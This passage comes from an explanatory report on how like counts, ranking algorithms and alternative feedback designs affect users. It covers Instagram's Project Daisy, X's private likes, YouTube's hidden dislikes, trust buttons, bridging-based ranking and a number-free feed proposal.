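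Facebook in 2020 also had different owners, users and ranking rules from X in 2023, and the 2024 experiment took place during a bitter election campaign. That experiment excluded about a quarter of the people screened because less than 5% of the content in their feeds was political, and an algorithm has less hostility to promote in such feeds.

All four studies can also show only what happens when individual users' feeds change, not what would happen if a whole country's did. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else keeps posting for the old algorithm. If ranking leads people to write angrier posts, those posts will appear in chronological feeds as well, and comparing the two types of feed will underestimate the harm.

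### How much of this is due to likes

None of these experiments changed only the weight given to likes. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including likes, replies, reposts and video views. Milli and colleagues tested the algorithm as a whole, so their results can't show whether likes made the feed angrier or calmer. With the 2023 weights, replies could easily have mattered more than likes.

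Looking at which posts the algorithm favours doesn't separate the effect of likes from that of reposts and comments either, because posts with more of one tend to have more of the others. In the feeds collected by Gauthier and colleagues, ranked posts had roughly five times as many likes, four times as many reposts and five times as many comments as chronological ones. Chuai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between likes and reposts in their sample of posts on X.

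The 2024 experiment gives one reason to doubt that likes are the main cause. Its participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. An algorithm that learned from their engagement might therefore show more hostility mainly because it showed more politics. Removing the hostile posts didn't clearly reduce liking either. Participants whose feeds had these posts removed liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

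That seems to conflict with the finding that Twitter's algorithm chose particularly angry political tweets. But the people in the 2024 experiment were responding to posts that X's algorithm had already selected. The moderate political posts among them may have been unusually funny or interesting, since the algorithm had selected them even though they didn't provoke outrage. Among all political posts, angry ones could still attract more likes.

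Researchers have tested the effects of shares more directly than those of likes. In another paper from the 2020 election project, Guess and colleagues found that reshares amplified political news but had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. A chronological feed on X doesn't remove the influence of sharing, because it still includes reposts. In data from February 2023, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that participants' chronological feeds included 7,400 accounts they followed and about 4,800 they didn't, which appeared because followed accounts had reposted them.

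X could learn much more by setting the weight of likes to zero for a random group of users and leaving the other weights alone. Researchers outside the company could only approximate this, because a browser extension can reorder the posts X sends but can't access all the posts X considered. Even X's own test wouldn't measure any effect of likes on the model's other predictions unless X also retrained the model without likes.

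Viewing time may be the hardest signal to sort into approval and disapproval, because people produce it without pressing anything. The Twitter algorithm that Milli and colleagues studied counted a user who lingered on a tweet for at least two minutes as engaged. The August 2026 code also predicts how many seconds someone will look at a post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. By Mick's reading in December, clicking into a post and staying for at least ten seconds was worth 0.385 points, a little over half as much as a like. Elena could easily spend ten seconds on a furious post and its replies without approving of any of them.

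## What happened when platforms hid counts

A platform can hide a like count from people and still use it in its ranking algorithm. Several platforms have hidden something since 2019, but they differed in what they hid and from whom. News reports can blur these differences. For example, Fortune (2024) referred to X's change as "the hidden like count", although X had hidden only the names of the people who liked a post.

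| Change | What disappeared | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook test, from 2019 | Like totals on other people's posts | The post's author |
| Instagram and Facebook option, from May 2021 | Like totals, for people who turn the option on | The post's author |
| Twitter's prototype app, 2019 | Like and retweet totals on replies | Anyone who tapped the reply |
| YouTube, from November 2021 | Dislike totals | The person who uploaded the video |
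| X, from June 2024 | The names of people who liked a post | The post's author |

All of them left follower counts in place.

### What hiding likes cost Instagram

The best-documented trial is the test on Instagram and Facebook known internally as Project Daisy. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced it in spring 2019 and hoped it would make the app feel "much less pressurized". If the onion-tea post had been in the test, its author would still have seen her 12,000 likes, but her readers would not have.

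The results became public because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to the US Congress and the financial regulator in 2021. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper by researchers at Harvard, reproduces the main figures.

| Measure on Instagram | Change when likes were hidden | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 |
| Clicks on adverts | −0.92% | ±0.30 |
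| Adverts seen in the feed | −0.06% | ±0.19 |
| Likes | −1.16% | ±0.32 |
| Comments | −2.13% | ±0.70 |
| New follows | −0.99% | ±0.44 |
| Time spent in the app | −0.29% | ±0.24 |

People saw about as many adverts as before but clicked on fewer of them. A 1% loss is $10 million for every $1 billion of revenue, although given the margin of error it could have been anywhere from $1 million to $19 million.

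The Harvard paper doesn't explain why clicks fell. In the WeChat experiment described earlier, showing a single like on an advert made people more likely to click on it. If Project Daisy hid the counts on adverts too, it may have removed some of that social proof. Time spent on Instagram also fell slightly, but only by about a third as much as clicks did.

Comments fell more than likes did, even though the test hid only the number of likes. This may be because people use the like count to decide which posts to look at properly. A participant in Instagram's research said he would normally scroll past a meme without reading it, but might read one with a hundred thousand likes. Another didn't care how many likes a friend's skateboarding video had, but wanted to see the number on a new video from someone else to judge how interesting it was. Similarly, the download counts in the music experiment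 mostly influenced which songs people tried.

Instagram also hoped that people would share more if nobody else could see when a post got few likes. In the test, the number of photos and videos posted to the feed rose by 2.6%, but the margin of error was 5.2 points, so we can't tell whether people did share more.

Facebook ran its own version only in Australia. Clicks on adverts fell by 0.43% and visits to the app by 0.45%. Revenue did not clearly change, but the margin of error was 2.3 points, so the test could easily have missed a loss as large as Instagram's.

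Australia was an odd choice for the test. Facebook's own researchers had completed a study of social comparison, which means judging yourself against other people, in June 2019, using surveys from 18 countries and 46 interviews in India, Mexico and the United States. According to The Wire, an Indian news site that obtained the document, the researchers expected hiding likes to reduce social comparison most in the United States and India. They also found that a user's country mattered almost twice as much as age or gender, so a test in Australia alone is fairly weak evidence of what would have happened on Facebook elsewhere.

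### Whether teenagers felt better

Accounts conflict on how the test affected teenagers. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* says that Project Daisy had positive effects on their wellbeing. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls* (2021) quoted an internal presentation that reported no improvement in overall wellbeing. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* (2026), Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive.

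The survey results in the Harvard paper's appendix explain most of the conflict. Instagram surveyed about 5,500 younger users in the seventh week of the test. Roughly half had been using the version without like counts. Their average answers, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Question to younger users | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
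| How much did you care about the likes on your posts? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding the likes on other people's posts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

Only the first row measures how people felt, and it hardly differs between the groups. The scores were also close in the third week (3.48 with counts and 3.50 without). The survey could detect small changes, since it showed a drop of 0.07 points in the third week among older users without counts. It would probably have detected an improvement of that size among younger users too.

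Younger users who couldn't see counts did think about likes a bit less. A randomly chosen user without counts would have compared likes less often than a randomly chosen user with them about 54% of the time. Those without counts also had a slightly better opinion of the new design, and the Harvard researchers seem to have based their positive interpretation partly on this. But the question was whether a design would be better, and someone can prefer a design without feeling happier.

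The Wall Street Journal's account is closer to the evidence on wellbeing. The Harvard paper is right that the test made likes matter less, though even that effect was small.

Some teenagers could still have benefited without it showing in the averages. According to Platformer, the experiment followed research that had linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. If hiding counts made one teenager in 20 feel a full point better and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.05, which the survey might well have missed. The published tables don't show separate results for girls or for people whose posts usually get few likes, the groups most likely to benefit.

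Facebook's survey is harder to use because the Harvard paper's text and table don't match. According to the text, younger users worried less about being judged and thought the change was good for them, but also found it harder to identify popular posts. The table shows the opposite on all three points. The most likely explanation seems to be that somebody swapped the table's two column headings, which would account for all three differences. General wellbeing was nearly the same in both groups (3.00 and 2.95), so the swap would make little difference to that result.

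In Facebook's interviews in India, several participants said they felt jealous when friends got more likes, yet most of them firmly opposed removing the counts. They may have valued the counts as information, or enjoyed the comparison when their own posts did well. Some admitted feeling happy if one of their posts made other people feel worse.

### How the test became an option that few people use

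Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended launching Project Daisy, although they called the case for it "a judgment call". They cited the very positive reaction from policymakers, journalists and academics, a reason that had more to do with Instagram's reputation than with its users. They recommended dropping the Facebook version because likes were "not a top concern for people" there. The Harvard researchers object that teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so an average could easily hide their concerns.

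Instagram planned to launch hidden counts in March 2020 but didn't. A later internal document described two choices: launch with further research and adjustments, or block the launch because it missed commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021, the company instead gave users an option to hide counts, off by default.

The US states that sued Meta over harm to children alleged that it declined to hide counts by default after estimating a 1% loss of advertising revenue. The documents show that revenue was one reason Meta hesitated, but not that it was the deciding one. The weak results on wellbeing also gave Meta a defensible reason to hesitate.

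Instagram left the option to hide likes off by default, which almost guaranteed that few people would use it. In *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, Grosser, the artist behind the number-hiding browser extensions, counted six taps to reach the setting that hides other people's likes. Hiding the likes on one's own posts took three more taps each time. Even then, Instagram showed users the totals for their own posts in notifications.

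An optional setting can achieve little if few people turn it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenage wellbeing at Instagram, testified that only 0.165% of teenagers, or about one in 600, turned on a separate Instagram feature that prompted them to take a break after long scrolling.

In August 2026, Meta settled with the states and agreed to hide like counts for teenagers by default. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that a judge signed the agreement on 26 August and that the agreement gave Meta six months to change its products. By about the end of February 2027, far more people should be using Instagram without like counts than ever chose to hide them.

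This will be a poor experiment. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who will have the new default, with 18-year-olds, who presumably won't. But Meta must also limit teenagers to two hours a day, block most features overnight and mute most notifications during school. If the 17-year-olds turn out to be happier, nobody will be able to say how much of the difference comes from hiding like counts. Meta could fix this by introducing the changes at different times within the six months for randomly chosen groups.

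### Hiding every number

Grosser thinks Instagram's test was bound to find little. He objects, as he did to the early trials, that authors could still see their totals and readers still had other numbers to judge by. He also criticises the number of taps required and the default setting, but those objections apply to the option launched in 2021, so they can't explain the earlier test results.

Grosser released his browser extensions, called Demetricators, for Facebook in 2012, Twitter in 2017 and Instagram in 2018. He says users report feeling less anxious, less competitive and less compelled to keep liking and posting.

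These reports are believable, but people who install such a tool probably dislike the numbers more than most and may expect to feel better without them. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how they would have felt after a few weeks with the numbers still visible. The Instagram survey was much stronger in this respect.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A teenager in Project Daisy still knew how many likes her own photograph had. One participant said the benefit was that only she would know if a post "flopped". Hiding the count from others reduces embarrassment but doesn't help with disappointment. A Demetricator hides the number from the author too, so it might have a larger effect on mood, even among ordinary users.

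Researchers could test this without a platform's help by paying people to install either a Demetricator or an identical-looking extension that does nothing. The 2024 experiment with hostile posts on X used a browser extension in a similar way. But a platform can try to stop people installing the tool. Grosser says that Facebook forced the Facebook Demetricator off Google's Chrome web store in 2016, until lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, got it reinstated. Instagram did the same to his Instagram version in 2020.

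### What happened when X hid the names

In June 2024, X hid the names of people who liked a post, rather than the number of likes as Project Daisy had done. Hiding names should reduce normative influence. For example, a teacher who agrees with a post about abortion might hesitate to like it if parents at her school could find out. If many people were holding back like this, likes on controversial posts should have risen after the change.

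Elon Musk reported a "massive increase" in likes. Chuai and colleagues tested whether likes rose specifically on posts that people might not want to be seen endorsing. They collected 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. The accounts considered risky to endorse belonged to politicians, political influencers, people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists, and performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. The researchers compared these with the accounts of actors, gamers, singers and technology influencers.

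X made likes private for everyone on the same day, so the researchers had no group with public likes for comparison. Instead, they looked at whether the gap in likes between risky and safe accounts changed. If likes had risen by 5% on both politicians' and singers' posts, the cause would probably be something other than the privacy change, such as more people using X.

Likes on the risky posts rose by about 1% relative to the others, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise. The researchers argue that any effect was less than 1% in either direction, which they consider too small to matter. Their margin of error is too wide to show that, because it allows for a rise of 3% or 4%, though not a much larger one.

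This comparison alone can't refute Musk's claim, because it would miss an increase that affected every account equally. Reposts stayed public, so the researchers also checked whether likes on the risky posts had risen relative to reposts of the same posts. They estimated a 1% relative fall, with a range from a 2.5% fall to a 0.5% rise. So likes on these posts didn't increase massively unless reposts did too. Musk may have been counting likes across all of X, including on posts by ordinary people, or only during the first few days.

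Likes did rise by about 13% for left-leaning political influencers and 6% for the extremists, but privacy probably wasn't the cause. Likes for actors also rose, by 11%, although few people risk their reputation by liking an actor's post. For the risky accounts, the increases disappeared when the researchers compared likes with reposts. The US presidential campaign under way at the time may have contributed to the increases.

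### Why people may not have used their new privacy

Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 American X users to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private.

| Topic | Public likes | Private likes |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and border security | 38.6 | 43.7 |
| Abortion | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| Transgender rights | 29.5 | 33.3 |
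| Art | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| Charities working to end hunger | 54.5 | 54.1 |

The survey found a modest increase in people's willingness to like controversial posts. According to the paper, individuals became more willing, but the change was too small to affect the group's average. This can't be right, because the average of everyone's individual changes always equals the change in the average. For abortion, both are 4.8 points. The researchers saw no group effect because they checked whether the margins of error around the two averages overlapped, which is a poor test when the same people answered both questions.

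People's survey answers therefore differed from what X's users did. The survey may exaggerate the effect, because asking the same question with "public" and "private" swapped makes the researcher's interest fairly obvious. People also often don't do what they say they would.

The change also gave users only limited privacy, because people can still see who liked their own posts, and a politician's staff may look. Some of the people most worried about being seen had probably already found other ways to hide their likes. Since the previous September, X had let paying subscribers hide the list of posts they had liked, and anyone could open a second account under another name.

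Many users may not have noticed the change. About 46% of the survey's participants first heard about it from the survey. But Chuai and colleagues got the same result when they looked at likes four months after the change, when more people would have known about it.

A small number of very active users supply most of the likes on X, and they may never have been shy about their opinions. If so, hiding who liked a post could matter a great deal to a nervous teacher who likes three posts a month, and still not visibly change the totals.

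### Hidden replies and hidden dislikes

In 2019, long before it became X, Twitter released a prototype app called twttr that hid each reply's like and retweet counts until the user tapped the reply. The app also used colours and indentation to show who was answering whom. Because Twitter made these changes together, it couldn't have known whether hiding the counts was responsible for any improvement in how politely people argued.

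YouTube's change in November 2021 was unusual because it hid dislike counts. Viewers could still click the dislike button, but only a video's uploader could see the total. YouTube wanted to discourage campaigns to attack creators by mass-disliking their videos, and said that hiding the count had reduced such attacks in tests. A reduction is plausible if attackers enjoy watching the number climb.

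Viewers lost a useful warning, however. If a video about onion-skin tea had 12,000 likes and 30,000 dislikes, a viewer could previously see that most people who rated it disapproved. After the change, she would see only the 12,000 likes, and the video would look popular. Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, made a similar objection, arguing that dislikes help people recognise bad videos quickly.

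Some of those 30,000 dislikes might have come from people who hated the presenter and had never watched the video. Dislikes can be as misleading as likes. But a viewer who sees both counts at least knows that people disagree, and most platforms have never shown both.

### A simulated platform with no totals

No large platform has removed follower counts, so the only evidence on the effect of removing them comes from a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg, whose simulated chronological feed came up earlier, also tested hiding repost and follower counts. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 500 users with personalities based on respondents to an American election survey. On each turn, a simulated user saw ten posts, half from accounts it followed and half from popular accounts it didn't. It could then write a post, repost one or follow someone.

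With the counts visible, the agents quickly sorted themselves into political camps. About 92% of the links between them stayed within one camp. Just 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts, and the more partisan agents had slightly more followers.

Hiding the counts made little difference to any of this, but the agents did become more active. Reposts rose from 52.5% to 58.6% of what they posted, and their rate of following others rose from 73.6% to 81.5%. The reasons they gave suggest that this was because they had often used follower counts to judge whether an account was influential enough to follow, and became less choosy without them.

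The result for the most reposted post looks more promising. It averaged 169 reposts with the counts hidden and 243 with them visible, even though the agents reposted more overall when counts were hidden. This is the result to expect from the music experiment, since a visible total helps the leader pull further ahead. But each figure is an average of only five runs, and the runs varied a lot. With the counts visible, the correlation between partisanship and followers ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, so only a fairly large effect of hiding counts would stand out.

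Half of each feed still consisted of posts chosen for their popularity. The simulation therefore hid the totals from the agents but not from the ranking system, as Instagram did.

Larooij and Törnberg describe their results as an upper limit on what such changes could achieve on a real platform, because they applied each change in an extreme form. That would be reasonable if the simulated agents behaved like people, but Instagram's test gives a reason to doubt that they do. When Instagram hid likes from real people, new follows fell by 1%, while the simulated agents followed more. The comparison isn't exact, because Instagram still showed follower counts. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about why people follow popular accounts and very little about what people do when there are no counts, so the agents may be least reliable on this question.

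The researchers acknowledge that such agents are hard to check against real behaviour, that the underlying models may be biased and that the simulation doesn't account for whether anyone would enjoy using the platform. The agents formed political camps, but nobody measured whether they disliked each other, so the simulation also provides no evidence about affective polarisation.

### What the trials didn't measure

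The trials on real platforms have hardly examined whether hiding counts reduces misinformation or political hostility, although people often propose it for those purposes. The published results of Project Daisy cover revenue, activity, mood and attitudes to likes. Chuai and colleagues counted likes on political posts, which shows whether people endorsed the posts but not whether the posts were true or made anyone angrier.

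The closest evidence on misinformation is indirect and comes from Facebook's Australian test. People with like counts hidden posted about 1.1% less. Reshares fell most clearly, by 1.7% (±1.1), with no clear change in original posts. Fewer reshares would slow the spread of both false and true stories. In the Yourfeed experiment, people without counts shared less true news and more false news, so hiding counts could reduce total sharing while increasing the proportion of shared news that is false.

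Facebook could have used its trial to measure whether hiding counts affected misinformation and polarisation. It already worked with fact-checkers who rated some of the stories on the site, so it could have compared how often users with hidden counts and users with visible ones reshared stories rated false. It could also have added a question about political opponents to the surveys it was already sending. Adding these measurements to a trial costs a platform very little, and outside researchers can't run trials on the same scale.

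### Who gains and who loses

The trials and experiments suggest the following trade-offs when a platform hides totals from everyone but the author. Some entries are based on measurements, while others are only predictions from the mechanism.

| Group | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Slightly less comparison with others | A quick way to find popular posts |
| Authors | Failures stay private | Successes stay private too |
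| Small accounts | A low total can't put readers off | A successful post looks like any other |
| Large accounts | Weak posts attract less comment | Less social proof on each post |
| Advertisers | Less risk of judging posts by fake likes | Fewer clicks, and fewer numbers to check |
| Outside researchers | None | Evidence of what spreads and who spreads it |

The effect on small accounts is the hardest to predict. Visible totals help whoever is already ahead, so hiding them should narrow the gap between large and small accounts. But Instagram users followed fewer new accounts during the test, and that matters more to someone with 300 followers than to a celebrity with 3 million. A stranger who finds a small account's best post can no longer see that 5,000 people liked it, but can still see that the account has 300 followers. Instagram must have had the data to compare small and large accounts,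 but the published tables don't include that comparison.

Advertisers who pay influencers would mostly find another way to check hidden counts. An influencer can still see her own totals, so a tea company could ask for a screenshot before paying her. But screenshots are easy to fake, and an honest influencer would have trouble proving that hers was real.

Hiding like counts also gives people less reason to buy fake likes, because readers can't see the total. The onion-tea post's author might still buy likes to influence the ranking, and she would be less likely to get caught, because nobody outside the company could notice that a post with two comments had 12,000 likes.

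When X hid the lists of who liked each post in June 2024, outsiders lost ways to check for bought likes, even though the totals stayed visible. Before then, a journalist who suspected a politician of buying likes could open the list and look for accounts with jumbled names and no photographs. Researchers could also check whether the same accounts kept liking the same posts. Now only the politician can see that list. The NATO researchers' method still works, because they can see who likes their own posts, but it identifies sellers' accounts and not their other customers.

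Chuai and colleagues found no effect from X hiding the names of people who liked posts. Their study relied on public like counts, which added up to 324 million likes. If X had hidden the counts too, only X could have checked the effect of the change.

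## Changing what is counted or how it is shown

Hiding a count also removes any useful information it contained. A platform could instead keep a number but change what it measures or how it appears. Most of the evidence on these alternatives comes from simulated platforms, where nobody was trying to cheat.

### Buttons for trust and distrust

Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, argue that people share false stories partly because these earn as many likes as true ones, so there is little reward for being careful. They tested buttons that relate more directly to truth. In their first experiment, 106 Americans saw 100 news posts, half of them true, and could click "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust" in any combination. The published averages work out to roughly these reactions per 100 readers.

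| Reaction | True post | False post |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 22 | 16 |
| Dislike | 22 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 23 |
| Distrust | 26 | 42 |

The "distrust" button separated true posts from false ones best, although about a quarter of readers distrusted a typical true post. Participants also used the new buttons more than the old ones, which would matter to a platform that wants people to keep clicking. Democrats and Republicans both told true from false better with the trust buttons, but Democrats improved more.

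Globig and colleagues then asked new participants to share or skip each post. Those who shared a post saw how many people had reacted to it. They thought the reactions were live, but these came from the first experiment. Sharing discernment was about 18 percentage points among people who saw trusts or distrusts, compared with 8 or 9 among those who saw likes, dislikes or nothing. In the next experiment, which showed both reactions of a pair together, discernment was 10 points with trusts and distrusts, 4 with likes and dislikes, and 1 with no feedback.

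The paper describes this as less sharing of misinformation with no loss of engagement. The sharing rates implied by its averages are less encouraging.

| Feedback on shared posts | True posts shared | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts only | 39% | 22% |
| Distrusts only | 41% | 24% |
| Likes only | 37% | 29% |
| Dislikes only | 40% | 31% |
| None | 32% | 24% |
| Trusts and distrusts (next experiment) | 41% | 31% |
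| Likes and dislikes (next experiment) | 33% | 28% |
| None (next experiment) | 26% | 25% |

People who saw both trusts and distrusts shared more false posts than people in the other two groups, but the increase in true posts was larger. The buttons therefore improved discernment, but they might not reduce the number of people who see the onion-tea claim.

The researchers also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence about a post until they have enough to decide. Compared with like feedback, trust feedback made people give more weight to evidence that favoured sharing true posts and skipping false ones. It didn't make them wait for more evidence before deciding.

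Effects on belief were small. When participants rated each post's accuracy from 0 to 100, their average error was 47.2 points with trust or distrust feedback and 50.6 with likes or dislikes. Answering 50 every time would give an error of 50. Trust feedback improved accuracy in three of the four experiments that measured it.

On a real platform, supporters of a party could click "distrust" on accurate stories that embarrass it, and companies that sell fake likes could sell fake trusts. Unlike a like count, a trust count would seem to show directly that other people believe a claim, so 12,000 fake trusts could make the onion-tea post more convincing than 12,000 fake likes would.

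Adding new buttons doesn't necessarily reduce use of the old ones. *Engagement by Design*, a study of Facebook business pages, found that posts with the new Reactions also got more likes and comments than they would have before. Posts without Reactions got slightly fewer, and both changes lasted at least six months.

### Showing approval beside disapproval

A platform can also show how many people disagreed. In the two experiments in *Others (dis-)endorse this so it must (not) be true* (Butler, Fay and Ecker, 2024), people saw claims and fact-checks with different balances of likes and dislikes. A high proportion of likes made people believe misinformation more, especially when a single percentage replaced the two totals. The balance had almost no effect on how well corrections worked. The researchers suggest that people rely on other people's approval mainly when they have little else to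 judge by.

A percentage is therefore useful only if the people who vote can judge the claim better than the reader can. If 12,000 people liked the onion-tea post and 30,000 disliked it, "29% approve" would be a clear warning. But if the author's followers see the post first and nearly all of them like it, "96% approve" could make the claim more believable than the like count alone would.

*How might a dislike option affect how people evaluate and engage* reports three experiments with 1,084 people who saw true and false news. Likes slightly increased belief and willingness to share. When a post already had many likes, dislikes reduced belief only if there were also many of them, and they had no detectable effect on willingness to share. A dislike count might therefore make readers doubt the news without stopping them from sharing it.

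Percentages also don't show how many people voted. Nine likes out of ten votes and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but if the voters were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points for the first and 2 for the second. A platform could wait for a minimum number of votes before showing a percentage.

Opponents could still organise mass dislikes, which was YouTube's reason for hiding its dislike totals. Showing or hiding a total also seems to change how people vote. *The effect of hiding dislikes* compared 478 of a news organisation's YouTube videos from before the change with 394 from after, and concluded that people had started using both the like and dislike buttons differently.

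### Likes per view

Suppose a cardiologist's warning about onion tea gets 12,000 likes, the same number as the original claim. The two posts look equally popular until the platform also shows how many times each was viewed.

| | Onion-tea post | Cardiologist's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Views | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Likes per 100 views | 0.4 | 4 |

The warning was ten times as likely to get a like each time someone saw it, although the feed may have shown it to more receptive people.

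This measure would be easy to sabotage by buying fake views for a rival's post, which brings no advantage under ordinary like counts. In the NATO researchers' 2025 test, ten euros bought about 156,000 views on X. At that price, the tea seller could add 2.7 million views to the cardiologist's post for about €173, lowering its rate to 0.4%, the same as the tea seller's.

### Waiting before showing a score

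Reddit lets each community's moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments. It also slightly alters displayed scores to make it harder for spammers to tell whether their votes counted.

The waiting-room example shows why a delay could help. If the nurse announced only the majority of the first 11 private answers, later patients might still copy it, but it would be based on 11 independent judgements instead of one or two.

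The experiments with single votes support the idea indirectly. If nobody could see a comment's score until 50 people had voted, one early upvote would probably have much less influence.

Reddit would also have to delay the use of votes in ranking, since an early downvote can push a comment far down the page even when its score is hidden. The delay has to end while many people have yet to see the post. If most people see a post within six hours, hiding its score for a day is almost the same as hiding it permanently.

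Waiting to show a post's like count makes small purchases of fake likes less useful. Fifty fake likes can dominate a new post's count, but they would be only 5% of the total if the platform waited until the post had 1,000 likes. Altering the displayed score also makes it harder for buyers to check that they received ten votes. Neither measure would do much about an order for 5,000 fake likes or votes.

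### Rounding and capping totals

Platforms already round large totals, so 12,340 likes might appear as "12K", but this hardly changes a reader's impression. A cap changes it more. LinkedIn shows "500+" for anyone with more than 500 connections, so someone with 600 looks the same as someone with 20,000.

Capping displayed likes at "500+" would have hidden the difference between low and high counts that influenced belief in the trivia experiment. But it wouldn't affect posts with only about 20 likes, such as most posts on Yourfeed.

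A cap might affect heavy users most. Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023) describes an experiment in the United States, Italy and Ireland that varied the likes on posts about pandemic restrictions. The like counts changed policy views only among people who used Facebook or Twitter for more than an hour a day.

Capping like counts could also harm a platform less than hiding likes did, because it would still show the first like on an advert, which was the one that increased clicks on WeChat.

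Buying likes above the cap would no longer impress readers, although it might still influence the ranking. Buying just enough to reach the cap would become more attractive. At Devumi's price of 0.9 cents per follower, an account with 450 followers could reach "500+" for 45 cents. A platform could make this harder by checking accounts that suddenly reach the cap.

### Credibility badges

A platform could show how reliable an account's past posts have been instead of how many people follow it. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* tested a coloured badge with a score from 0 to 100. The researchers asked 415 Americans to respond to 80 claims on a simulated network and try to gain as many followers as possible. Some participants saw a badge on every account, including their own, which started at 50.

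Sharing a true post raised a participant's score by about one point, and sharing a false one lowered it by the same amount. Liking a post had half that effect. Flagging a false post as misleading raised the score by about 1.5 points, while flagging a true one lowered it by 1.5.

People with badges liked and shared fewer false posts and flagged more of them, with no clear change in how they treated true posts overall. They also believed true claims more and false claims less. The badges on other people's accounts were only a modest guide to the truth, since the account behind a randomly chosen true post had a higher score than the one behind a randomly chosen false post about 66% of the time. The researchers suspect the badges also worked as a constant reminder to think about accuracy.

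In another part of the experiment, participants read that spreading misinformation was wrong and that more than 80% of Americans thought it very important to share only accurate content. Reading this reduced belief in false claims, but only the badge clearly reduced sharing of them.

Every post in the experiment came with accurate comments that confirmed or refuted it. A real platform would have to decide what was true before it could score anyone, and many claims are too vague or new to check. The researchers suggest updating scores later, once a fact-check is available. AI could check more claims, but three experiments in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* found that accurate AI ratings helped people and wrong ones could mislead them.

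A dishonest account could also build up credibility before spreading a lie. Under the experiment's rules, somebody could share 30 easy facts, such as the capital of France, and reach a score of about 80. One damaging lie would then reduce it to 79. The badge would make that lie more believable, and it could do the same for a mistake by a normally reliable news organisation. A larger penalty for harmful claims would help, but the platform would then have to judge harm as well as truth.

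### Counting agreement between opposing camps

A post can get thousands of likes from one political camp and almost none from the other. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that get approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, describe one method that multiplies the approval rates of the different groups.

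Suppose 900 left-wing and 100 right-wing users rate two posts.

| | Partisan post | Widely accepted post |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing approval | 90% | 75% |
| Right-wing approval | 10% | 75% |
| Total likes | 820 | 750 |
| Approval rates multiplied | 0.09 | 0.56 |

The partisan post gets more likes because its supporters outnumber everyone else, but it has a much lower bridging score. A platform could use the score to rank posts or to show readers a label such as "liked by people who often disagree".

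X's Community Notes is the best-known working system of this kind. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X generally shows a note to everyone only if people who have tended to disagree in the past both rate it as helpful. The system doesn't need to ask how anyone votes, because it estimates each rater's viewpoint from earlier ratings. In simplified form, it predicts a rating like this:

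predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

When mainly one side approves of a note, the last term accounts for much of that approval, so the note's own helpfulness score stays low. To score high, a note needs approval that shared views can't explain. Cheng and colleagues cite a study titled *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, which is encouraging for notes but doesn't show what would happen if a platform applied the same method to likes.

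A bridging score also measures agreement between camps rather than accuracy. If people on the left and right were equally keen on home remedies, the onion-tea post would get an excellent score, while an accurate report about one party's corruption could get a poor one. The method is better suited to reducing the reward for expressing contempt than to finding false health claims.

Fake likes from the camp that already supports a post would barely raise its score. In the example, 1,000 more left-wing accounts would raise the partisan post's score only from 0.09 to about 0.095. But about 140 fake accounts that passed as right-wing would be enough to raise it to the widely accepted post's score, because there are so few genuine right-wing raters. At $0.10 each, phone codes for 140 X accounts would cost $14. The forger would also have to make each account rate posts as a right-wing user would.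 This takes time, but AI can now automate this sort of work.

### The number-free feed

The white paper by Cheng and colleagues, most of whom are at Columbia University, also includes a one-page proposal for a "number-free feed", which would remove public totals for likes, shares and followers. People could still react to a post, but only its creator would see the feedback. The platform would use it to choose what to show next.

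| Hoped-for benefit | Problem the paper admits |
|---|---|
| Less comparison and a healthier mood | People might post less without visible likes |
| Posts compete on their ideas | Good posts are harder to find |
| Newcomers don't look unpopular | Creators lose proof of popularity for sponsors |
| Bots gain little from numbers nobody sees | Ranking becomes opaque if it still uses the counts |

The proposal doesn't resolve a conflict in the last row, because bot operators would still benefit from fake reactions if reactions influenced the feed. The paper suggests giving creators an analytics dashboard they can show sponsors, and letting users add tags such as "informative" to help others find good posts. Publicly showing the total number of these tags would reintroduce a visible count.

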